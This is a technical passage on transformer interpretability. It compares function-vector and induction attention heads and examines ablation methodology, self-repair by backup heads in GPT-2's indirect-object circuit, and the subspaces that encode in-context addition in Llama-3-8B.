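### Finding function-vector heads

Heads that carry information about the task do exist. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them by testing whether a head's output could help a model whose examples were useless. Their method works as follows:

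1. Take many prompts for one task $t$, such as giving the opposite of a word, and average each head's output at the last token. The result is the head's task mean, $\bar{a}^{t}$.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows which task to perform. Call the new prompt $\tilde{p}$.
3. Run the model on $\tilde{p}$ and record the probability of the correct answer $y$ to the final query.
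4. Run it again with one head's output replaced by its task mean, and record the increase in the probability of $y$:

$$\text{effect}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. The head's score is the average effect over many prompts and tasks. For example, suppose a shuffled antonym prompt ends with "hot" and the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.10. If replacing one head's output raises this to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The task mean comes from prompts about many different words, so it contains mostly information about the task and little about any particular answer.

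Todd and colleagues then added up the task means of the highest-scoring heads to get a single "function vector" for the task. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used ten of its 448 heads. Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8% for prompts with shuffled answers, and from 5.5% to 57.5% for prompts with no examples. These figures only include queries that the model answers correctly with ten good examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with an antonym without the vector, but did so 67.7% of the time with it.

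A high function-vector score shows that a head's output can supply missing information about the task. A head can score highly even if ablating it does little harm when the examples are good, because other heads may carry the same information.

Todd and colleagues also found that these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. This looks like the induction pattern, although some of the heads do not attend this way on other repeated text. A head can therefore have both a high induction score and a high function-vector score. This makes Crosbie and Shutova's ablations harder to interpret, because they did not compute function-vector scores and may have removed some function-vector heads.

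### Separating two overlapping rankings

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They computed function-vector scores on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, with ten examples per prompt. They used mean ablation for the main results, and zero ablation gave similar results.

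The two scores are related, although few heads rank at the very top for both. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the top 2% of a model with 1,024 heads is only 20 heads, and two random groups of that size would share less than one head on average.

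This relation becomes a problem when an experiment ablates more heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head at the 93rd percentile for induction ranks about 72nd. Ablating the top 20 induction heads leaves it intact, but ablating the top 100 removes it. The larger ablation therefore removes many function-vector heads too, so any loss of accuracy could come from either group. In Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations, the two curves did converge as the number of ablated heads grew.

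Yin and Steinhardt therefore used exclusive rankings. For the induction ablation, they set aside the top 2% of function-vector heads and ablated the highest-scoring induction heads among the rest. For the function-vector ablation, they set aside the top 2% of induction heads. With these rankings, ablating induction heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced it considerably, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects. They conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

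This is good evidence that the heads most specialised for induction are not the main source of few-shot accuracy on these tasks. There are, however, three reasons to be careful about the comparison:

- The function-vector score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, although on different tasks from the test. The induction score only measures attention on random tokens. A ranking based on effects should find influential heads more easily than one based on attention, whatever mechanism the heads use.
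- The exclusion covers only the top 2%. An "induction" set can still contain the function-vector heads just below that cut-off, and the reverse is also true.
- The function-vector heads stay in place during the induction ablation, so they might make up for some of the loss.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, but no induction head had started as a function-vector head. This may explain why induction and function-vector scores are correlated. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before there were strong function-vector heads. Induction heads may well therefore matter more for few-shot tasks early in training than at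 the end.

The conflict with Crosbie and Shutova is partly due to the tasks. When the answer is "Foo" or "Bar", it is already in the prompt, so a head that copies the right label is enough. For many of Todd and colleagues' tasks, such as translation, the answer is not in the prompt, so copying cannot produce it. Bajaj and colleagues tested pure few-shot copying by showing models lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact repetition, and then giving them a new list to repeat. Ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating random ones in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, from the two model families that had learned the task reliably. This experiment and Crosbie and Shutova's are worth repeating with exclusive rankings, to check whether induction heads remain important when the answer can be copied.

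### Different effects at different positions

Yin and Steinhardt got the opposite ranking when they used the loss-based score from Olsson and colleagues. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed this score more than ablating function-vector heads, although the difference was smaller in larger models.

This score is the difference between the losses at two positions, so it does not change when the harm is equal at both. Checking the loss at each position also shows that shared harm.

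In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) measured how much ablating heads raised the loss at each position in three models of roughly 3 billion parameters. The first was an ordinary 36-layer model. The second was "depth-grown", meaning it began training with four layers and reached 36 by duplicating blocks of layers. The third was "looped" and ran the same block of eight layers twice. The researchers used exclusive rankings and ablated 9% of the heads, about 51 in the ordinary model.

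After the first few tokens, ablating function-vector heads raised the loss more than ablating induction heads did, but this increase then largely levelled off, while the increase from ablating induction heads kept growing with position. Ablating induction heads eventually raised the loss more in the grown and looped models, but in the ordinary model function-vector heads remained more important even for late tokens. Yet ablating induction heads reduced in-context learning more in all three models, as measured by the loss-based score, including the ordinary model, where those heads mattered less for predicting late tokens.

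Ablating function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads in all three models. Induction heads mattered more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, at least when Kapl and colleagues ablated many of them. They trained only one model of each kind at this size, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

Kapl and colleagues also replaced the heads' outputs at every position when measuring loss, but in the few-shot tasks only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens the model then generated. This left the heads' outputs on the examples intact. The few-shot setup could therefore miss an induction head that helps the model process the examples, but it should capture most of what a function-vector head does, because the function-vector score also measures outputs at the last token.

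### Choosing the random heads

The effect of ablating random heads depends on which layers they come from. Crosbie and Shutova ran their experiments twice, with different controls. The first time, they took random heads from any layer except the last, and ablating 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy on the repetition task by 0.1 points. The second time, they took random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, and accuracy fell by 11.6 points. They also switched from zero ablation to mean ablation, so the layers may not explain the whole difference. For the induction heads themselves, though, the two kinds of ablation gave similar results (54.3% and 51.5%). Heads in these layers therefore probably matter more than average for the task, which makes the layer-matched control fairer.

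If high-scoring heads were not excluded from the random pool, a random set of 200 from 1,024 heads would contain about four of the top 20, which would make the control more harmful and the difference smaller. But excluding the top 300, as Bajaj and colleagues did, leaves only 724 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and two random sets of 300 from this pool will share about 124 heads on average. Repeated draws will therefore tend to give similar results, so close agreement between them is weak evidence that the control is reliable.

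Ablating random heads often improved the result in their experiments. When it does, the gap between the two curves combines the harm from ablating induction heads with the gain from ablating other heads, so it is better to compare each curve with the intact model as well as with the other curve.

### Reading a curve of accuracy against k

The results of a top-k ablation usually appear as a curve of accuracy against the number or percentage of heads ablated. A second curve shows accuracy when random heads are ablated instead.

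**Chance level.** A drop of 40 points means different things when chance is 50% and when it is 25%. If $c$ is the chance level, $A_0$ the intact accuracy and $A_k$ the accuracy after ablating $k$ heads, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains is

$$R_k = \frac{A_k - c}{A_0 - c}$$

In Crosbie and Shutova's table, ablating the top 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B lowers accuracy by 39.8 points on the repetition task and 37.5 points on the word pairs with four labels. The drops are similar, but $R_k$, the fraction of above-chance accuracy that remains, is (51.5 − 50)/(91.3 − 50) ≈ 4% for the first task and (40.8 − 25)/(78.3 − 25) ≈ 30% for the second. Once a curve has reached chance, it cannot show further harm, so a flat section there does not mean that the remaining heads are irrelevant.

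A curve can also be flat because the model never had the ability. In the main test by Bajaj and colleagues, with lists of 500 words, instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the word that induction would predict a probability of 0.00065 with one induction head ablated and 0.00059 with 300 ablated. If every word in the list were equally likely, each would have a probability of up to 0.002, so there was no preference for the ablation to remove. Curves can also go up and down. For instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the probability was 0.024 with 20 heads ablated, 0.033 with 40 and 0.014 with 100, so a result for a single value of $k$ could be misleading.

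**Task format.** Crosbie and Shutova took the most probable of the possible labels as the model's answer. With two labels, a badly damaged model will still score about 50%. When a model has to generate the answer itself, chance accuracy is close to zero, and the model can also fail by answering in the wrong form. Accuracies from the two formats are therefore not directly comparable, and a steeper accuracy curve for generated answers does not necessarily mean that the model has lost more knowledge of the task.

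Ablation can harm a model in ways unrelated to the examples in its prompt. Without examples, Llama-3-8B answers yes-or-no questions about a passage with 77.8% accuracy. Ablating a random 1% of heads lowered this by 5.9 points, while ablating the top 1% of induction heads lowered it by 1.1 points. Testing the task without examples helps to separate this general damage from harm to the model's use of examples. On these questions, ablating the top 3% of induction heads lowered accuracy by 2.1 points with no examples and 9.7 points with ten, so most of the damage was specific to the few-shot prompt. This check only works if the model performs above chance without examples. For other tasks, the model's loss on ordinary text is a useful substitute. Ablating function-vector heads made the models of Kapl and colleagues worse at predicting ordinary documents, so these heads do not serve few-shot prompts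 alone.

**Number of control draws.** If the selected heads are no more important than a random set, ablating them still has a one-in-four chance of doing more harm than ablating any of three random sets. With 16 random sets, the chance falls to one in 17, or about 6%. Kapl and colleagues used three draws for the few-shot tasks and 16 for the loss-based score. Their plots show the standard error of the random sets' average. With 16 draws, the spread between individual sets is four times as large, so a selected set can fall well outside the plotted band and still be within the normal range for random sets. The number of test questions matters too. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about five points for a single task, and averaging over 19 such tasks reduces it to about one point.

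## When heads stand in for one another

An ablation measures how well the rest of a model performs without certain heads, which can differ from what those heads contribute when present. Ablating an important head may have little effect if other heads can do the same work. Ablating a head that only supplies information to other heads may destroy a behaviour that the ablated head does not perform itself. Both problems occur in one small circuit that researchers have mapped in unusual detail.

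### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

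A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The researchers found 26 heads that together implement roughly this rule. Three groups do most of the work:

- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this signal to the last position, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
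- Name-mover heads attend from the last position to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over sentences that had the same template but three different names. The shared template preserved the grammar. Because no name was repeated, the average contained no information about which name to discard.

The name movers were found with path patching, which gives a head the output it would have on a three-name sentence, but only along its direct route to the logits, while all other heads keep their normal outputs. Three heads stood out for raising the logit difference. In a separate test of copying, the name these heads attended to was among their top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that they copy the name in the intact model.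 Yet ablating all three together reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

### Finding the backup heads

To find out why, the researchers repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated. Several heads that had previously contributed little now had the largest direct effects. The researchers labelled eight of them "backup name-mover heads", using a cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers; two others copy both names equally, and the remaining two mainly attend to the subject. Two "negative" heads also contributed to the recovery. They normally lower the logit of the right name, but after the ablation one lowered it less and the other raised it.

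Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the ablation on their own prompts and found a slightly larger drop in logit difference, from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check whether this rise had preserved the behaviour, they ablated the name movers again and fixed the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. The logit difference fell by about another 0.6. The backups still made their normal contribution, so the extra loss came from blocking their response to the ablation.

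Gong and colleagues also search for backups by ablating each head in the intact model and again with the name movers already ablated. They then rank heads by how much their effect on the model's output increases. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and damage, the figure fell to 40%. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular name movers rather than to damage in general.

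The 94% is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their effects after the same ablation. Gong and colleagues also ran 12 tests, covering four mechanisms, that did not depend on that choice. Their ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of the tests, but only weakly, with an average rank agreement of 0.12. The method seems useful for suggesting candidates, which experimenters should then test by freezing or ablating them.

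Backups also make it harder to tell when a description of a circuit is complete. One test is to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues' full circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference, and a simpler circuit without the backups or the negative heads came closer, within about 0.1. But when the name movers are ablated from both the simpler circuit and the model, only the model still works. The full circuit passed this second test, but an automated search found other sets of heads whose removal made it differ from the model by up to 3.09.

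### A worked example with two heads

In one hypothetical model, head A adds 4 to the logit difference, and head B, in a later layer, adds 4 only when A's output is missing. The rest of the model contributes −1. In a second model, A and B each add 4 regardless of the other's output.

| Heads ablated | Logit difference with a backup | Logit difference with two independent heads | Answer in both models |
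|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 | 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 | Right |
| A | 0 + 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 + 4 − 1 = 3 | Right |
| B | 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 | 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 | Right |
| A and B | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Wrong |

In both models, ablating either head has no effect on accuracy, and ablating both reduces it to zero. The logit difference distinguishes the two cases. Write $\delta_A$, $\delta_B$ and $\delta_{AB}$ for the drops in logit difference after ablating A, B and both. The interaction between the heads is

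$$I_{AB} = \delta_{AB} - \delta_A - \delta_B$$

Subtracting the effects of ablating each head alone from the effect of ablating both gives 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 with a backup head and 8 − 4 − 4 = 0 with two independent heads. In the model with independent heads, no head changes its behaviour. The only reason the loss doesn't lower accuracy is that the model has more evidence than it needs.

Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone would give A and B scores of zero in the backup model, so neither would enter the top k. A greedy search has the same problem at its first step. Measuring each head's direct effect on the logits would reveal A, which has an effect of 4 in the intact model. B has no direct effect there, so finding it requires ablating A first.

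### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout might still encourage it.

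They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. One was the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The other was the total effect of ablating the layer by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

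In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 increased the direct effect of those in layer 20. Other attention layers barely changed. Several later feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit now lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads in several families of models, using text similar to the models' training data instead of one narrow task. They found self-repair was common but imperfect. Its size varied a lot from prompt to prompt, so an average can hide prompts on which ablating a head does much more harm than usual. They also identified two causes of self-repair that do not require a backup head.

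**Rescaling.** Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. If a head's output makes the stream larger, removing that output makes the divisor smaller and every other contribution larger. Suppose the divisor falls from 10 to 9 and the other components had supplied 3.0 of the logit difference. They now supply 3.0 × 10/9 ≈ 3.3, although their outputs have not changed.

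Some neurons in later layers normally cancel part of what a head has written. When the head is ablated, these neurons cancel less. The feed-forward blocks in McGrath and colleagues' model behaved this way, and so did the negative heads in the indirect-object circuit.

Rescaling explains little of the growth in the backup name movers' effect. When Gong and colleagues held the divisor at its normal value, the backups kept about 80% of that growth. But rescaling is still worth checking for an unfamiliar head, because a later head's contribution to the logits can grow after an ablation even if the head does exactly what it did before.

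### Five induction heads and their neighbours

Redundancy also affects the ablation of induction heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang (2026) used only a model's weights to measure how well the directions each head writes to match those that later heads read from. An algorithm then grouped strongly connected heads into communities. In each of six models, Wang ablated the community with most of the strongest induction heads.

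The test was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the copy. In GPT-2 small, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21 nats, so the gain was 12.40 nats. The table gives the percentage of this gain that each ablation removed, which can exceed 100% if the copy becomes harder to predict than the first block. Each control is the median of five random sets of heads, matched to the community either in total size or in the number of heads per layer.

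| Model | Community size | Five strongest induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
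| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Ablating the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The lowest figure, for GPT-2 large, may understate how much that model uses induction heads. Five heads are only 0.7% of its heads, compared with 3.5% in GPT-2 small, and it may have many other induction heads just below the top five. The highest figure, for GPT-Neo-125M, is also hard to interpret, because ablating random sets of 32 heads did enormous damage in that model. Richard Wang treats it as a caveat and not as evidence. The 60.8% for GPT-2 small is more reliable, since ablating random sets of five heads destroyed at most 1.4% of the gain.

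He also ablated parts of the GPT-2 small community separately. Ablating its main previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and ablating the 24 others, excluding the five induction heads, destroyed 13.5%. One of the five random sets matched to those 24 heads destroyed 36.1%, so the 13.5% is not clearly more than chance. But ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, while no matched random set destroyed more than 3.5%. This is probably because several heads can supply the induction heads with information about the previous token, so that information is lost only when most of the heads supplying it are ablated.

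The five induction heads and the other 25 heads show the opposite pattern. Their separate effects, 60.8% and 72.9%, add up to more than the 94.7% effect of ablating the whole community. This would happen if the two groups formed a chain, because ablating either one would stop the copying, and much of the same loss would be counted twice. Heads that depend on one another tend to have a joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects, while heads that can replace one another have a larger one.

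### What the two controls show in Pythia-2.8B

In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Ablating it removed 97.1% of the gain, compared with 2.9% for the size-matched control and 90.5% for the layer-matched control. The two control results are compatible because the controls test different things.

The size-matched control drew five random sets of 443 heads from the 581 outside the community. The model can lose 43% of its heads this way and still copy almost perfectly, so the number of ablated heads does not explain the damage. The damage could still depend on which layers the heads are in, because the community may be concentrated in layers that matter more. The five sets also overlap heavily, as Bajaj and colleagues' largest ones did, with any two sharing about 338 heads on average.

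The layer-matched control was meant to rule out an effect of the layers, but the community holds more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers had too few other heads, so 222 of the 443 control heads came from the community. The control therefore cannot show whether the 90.5% arises because any heads in these layers are important or because removing half of the community is enough to stop the copying. A better test would ablate equal numbers of members and non-members in each layer, which would mean leaving part of the community in place.

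Even with a perfect control, the 97.1% would not show that 443 heads perform induction. A much smaller group inside the community might account for nearly all of the lost induction gain. Some of the ablated heads may also help predict text in general. The induction gain does not measure that role, because even an intact model cannot predict the random tokens in the first block. Loss on ordinary text is a better check. Ablating the community raised it by 0.51 nats in GPT-2 small and by 4.8 nats in GPT-2 large, so the result for the larger model includes much general damage.

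### Heads that inform other heads

Changing a head's output can cause a large drop in the logit difference even if the head doesn't write the answer. In the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those they would have produced if the two people had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend, rather than by copying the name to the output.

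On repeated random tokens, two heads in the same circuit meet both of Olsson and colleagues' criteria for induction heads. In the sentences about Mary and John, these heads signal that "John" has occurred before and where. Copying the word that followed the first "John" would not help. Ablating the heads would lower performance, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model completes the sentence by induction.

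Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence by examining the attention of later heads as well as the model's accuracy. They built sequences from chunks containing the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". After "c", the next token is "a" in the second chunk and "b" in the third, so a head that attends to every token that followed an earlier "c" picks up conflicting predictions. In more complex sequences, they also arranged the chunks into larger repeating units.

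In three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the token that had followed the current one in the right kind of chunk. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance, while the largest model stayed somewhat above chance. To find out where the induction heads got their information about context, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current chunk was the same type as the previous one. They called a head "context-matching" if its classifier was more than 85% accurate.

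Zeroing the context-matching heads sharply reduced the models' accuracy, while zeroing the same number of random heads did much less harm. Zeroing the context-matching heads also made the remaining induction heads attend less to the right context, which suggests that this disruption caused at least part of the drop in accuracy. Taken alone, the drop would fit the idea that context-matching heads predict the next token themselves.

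In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers ablated a context-matching head in layer 13 that attends to the previous token, and examined the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, an ability it should have lost under the standard account of the induction circuit. However, it almost completely lost its preference for those tokens in the right context. Saanum and colleagues conclude that the ablated head carried information about the wider context as well as the previous token. Other previous-token heads may have continued to supply the information about the previous token, which would make the ablated head redundant for that information but not for the wider context.

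### Damage from the replacement value

The choice of replacement can make a head look more important than it is. Suppose a head writes 7 when the right answer is "Mary", as it is on three quarters of the prompts, and 3 when it is "John". Later layers subtract 5 and use the result, so +2 favours "Mary" and −2 favours "John". The rest of the model adds 1.5 to the logit of the right name. The intact logit difference is then 3.5 on every prompt, and the model would still be right every time without any information from the head.

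The table shows the results of four replacements, including Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which replaces a head's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. If the two names are the only possible answers, the loss on a prompt with logit difference $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

| Replacement | Value | Logit difference, "Mary" prompts | Logit difference, "John" prompts | Average loss | Accuracy |
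|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 or 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | −3.5 | 6.5 | 2.65 | 25% |
| Resample | 7 or 3, at random | 3.5 or −0.5 | −0.5 or 3.5 | 0.38 | 62.5% |
| Mean | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 100% |
| Optimal | 5.68 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 100% |

Zero ablation does the most harm because later layers still subtract 5, which produces a strong signal for "John" on every prompt. Resample ablation uses only values that the head produces, but it often supplies the value for the wrong name, so it adds false information as well as removing the correct information. Mean ablation avoids both problems here, although it uses a value, 6, that later layers don't normally receive.

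Optimal ablation can never raise the loss more than the other three. Write $L(a)$ for the average loss when the head's output is fixed at $a$ on every prompt, $\mu$ for the mean output, and $a(X')$ for the output on a random other prompt. Then

$$\min_a L(a) \;\le\; L(0), \qquad \min_a L(a) \;\le\; L(\mu), \qquad \min_a L(a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(a(X'))\big]$$

The last inequality holds because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value it includes. Any increase in loss that remains under optimal ablation is damage that no constant could avoid. However, the experimenter has to search for the best constant for each head or set of heads, and the search can favour answers that are common in the data. In the example, the best constant is above 5 because "Mary" is right more often, so the model partly makes up for the lost information with a better guess.

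Wang and colleagues used mean ablation partly because they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Richard Wang also used mean ablation, to keep the constant part of each head's output. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect of resample ablation varied considerably with the prompt that supplied the replacement, so the method needs many samples. Saanum and colleagues used zero ablation, so some of the damage from removing context-matching heads could come from losing the constant part of their output. Their random-head control corrects for this only if the constant part matters about as much in random heads.

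None of these replacements prevents self-repair. A poor replacement makes the drop larger, and a backup head makes it smaller. These errors can partly cancel, leaving a moderate drop that measures neither the head's normal contribution nor how much the model depends on it.

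## In-context addition traced to a few heads and a few dimensions

PCA can help identify what information a head carries when the experimenter knows exactly how the prompts differ. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combined PCA with ablation on a task with one hidden number.

Each prompt contains five examples of adding the same number $k$, followed by a query. With $k=7$, a prompt might be "3→10#41→48#12→19#60→67#8→15#25→", and the correct answer is 32. The inputs run from 1 to 100 and $k$ runs from 1 to 30. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers 87% of these prompts correctly.

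### Choosing heads by optimisation

Like Todd and colleagues, Hu and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs would make a good function vector. For every head $h$ and every $k$, they averaged the head's output at the final arrow over 100 prompts. The queries in those prompts were the numbers 1 to 100, once each, so the average $h_k$ contains information about $k$ but little about any particular query. They then took prompts with no examples, such as "25→", and added a weighted sum of these averages about a third of the way through the model:

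$$v_k(c) = \sum_h c_h\, h_k$$

The weights $c_h$ lie between 0 and 1. Gradient descent chose them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{k,x}\big[\text{loss on the answer } x+k\big] + \lambda \sum_h c_h$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. The second term penalises every weight above zero, so a head keeps its weight only if it improves the answers enough. Training used 25 of the 30 values of $k$. On the other five, the weighted sum gave 87% accuracy, compared with 92% for normal prompts, so the choice of heads also works for values of $k$ outside the training set.

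Only 33 heads had weights above 0.2, and the other 991 had weights below 0.01. Adding the outputs of the 33 heads without weights gave 85% accuracy. The 33 heads that ranked highest by Todd and colleagues' function-vector score gave only 31%, although 13 heads were in both sets. One likely reason is that Todd and colleagues score each head separately, while the optimisation selects heads that work well together. The optimisation also has an advantage because it trains directly on the kind of test used for the comparison.

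### From 33 heads to three

Some of the 33 heads might carry only general information, such as the fact that the answer should be a number. To find them, Hu and colleagues used mean ablation. They replaced $h_k$ with the head's average over all values of $k$, which removes the information about $k$.

When only the 11 selected heads in layers 13 and 15 kept their information about $k$, accuracy was still 83%. When those 11 lost it and the other 22 kept it, accuracy was 5%. The researchers then tested the 11 heads one at a time. A single head's output was usually too small to change the answer, so they multiplied it by whatever factor worked best.

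| Heads that keep their information about $k$ | Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 2 | 6 | 85% |
| Layer 15, head 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Layer 13, head 6 | 5 | 66% |
| Best of the other eight | Best for that head | 19% |
| Layer 15, head 2 | 1 | 21% |
| The top two together | 1 | 61% |
| The top three together | 1 | 79% |

The 79% accuracy comes from a model in which all 1,024 heads still process the query, not just three. The mean ablation applies only to the vector that the experimenters add, and they add it around layer 11, earlier than these heads normally write to the residual stream. The result shows that the three heads' outputs, together with the average outputs of the other 30, give the rest of the model enough information to add the right number.

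A separate experiment tested whether the model needs the heads on normal five-example prompts. Mean-ablating all three reduced accuracy from 87% to 43%. As a control, Hu and colleagues ablated 20 random sets of three from the other 30 selected heads, and accuracy stayed at 86% or more for 95% of these sets. This control is demanding because it draws from the selected heads, but only eight of the 30 are in layers 13 and 15, so a typical random set would contain at most one head from those layers.

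The remaining 43% accuracy is far above the 3% or so expected from guessing among 30 values with no information about $k$. Other heads must therefore be able to supply much of the same information, either all the time or in response to the ablation.

### Six directions in each head

Hu and colleagues next applied PCA to each of the three heads separately, using a data matrix whose rows were the 30 vectors $h_1, \dots, h_{30}$, one for each value of $k$. A head's output has 128 dimensions, but the top six components explained 97% of the variance in each head. With 30 vectors, the top six always explain at least about 21%.

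To check whether the six components are also enough for the model to do the task, the researchers projected each head's vectors onto that head's own six components and repeated the test with the function vector. Accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%.

It makes sense that the 30 vectors vary along only a few directions, because $k$ is the only thing that differs systematically between them. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose more generally that when tasks differ along only a few underlying coordinates, the task information that experimenters can recover should lie mostly in a small subspace. They do not claim that finding the subspace reveals the full circuit.

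To see how the six directions represent $k$, Hu and colleagues plotted each coordinate against $k$. The first five showed partly repeating patterns. One component can mix several patterns, so the researchers searched for linear combinations of the six coordinates that matched pure waves of the form

$$f_T(k) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{T} + \varphi\right)$$

where $T$ is the period and $\varphi$ shifts the wave. They found six good matches, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The two waves with period 10 have different shifts.

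A wave with a period of 10 has the same value for $k=7$ and $k=17$ (about −0.31 if $\varphi=0$), so it can identify the unit digit but not the tens digit. A wave with a period of 50 distinguishes them, with values of about 0.64 and −0.54. Hu and colleagues call the four directions with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 10 the unit subspace, and the two with periods of 25 and 50 the magnitude subspace.

The data do not fully support the name "period 50". With $k$ between 1 and 30, the wave never completes a cycle, so there is no evidence that it repeats. We can conclude only that this coordinate changes gradually as $k$ grows, which is enough for a rough measure of magnitude.

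### Keeping or removing the directions

If the unit subspace encodes the unit digit, changing it should cause errors in the answer's unit digit. Suppose the query is 25 and $k$ is 17, so the answer is 42. A model that has lost the unit digit might answer 44, while one that has lost the magnitude of $k$ might answer 32.

Hu and colleagues tested this on head 2 in layer 15. When they kept only the unit subspace, the model usually got the unit digit right even though it often got the whole answer wrong. When they removed the unit subspace, errors in the unit digit became common and accounted for nearly all the wrong answers. They report analogous results for the magnitude subspace and for the other two heads, with slightly weaker evidence for the head in layer 13.

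Removing the direction with period 2, which they expected to encode whether $k$ is odd or even, did little harm. This may be because the model can get parity from the other directions. Two differently shifted waves with a period of 10 place the ten unit digits around an ellipse, and identifying the digit also reveals whether it is odd. They suggest instead that the harm was small because a random guess about parity is right half the time. That seems less likely, since guessing should still produce errors in about half the cases, which would be a large increase.

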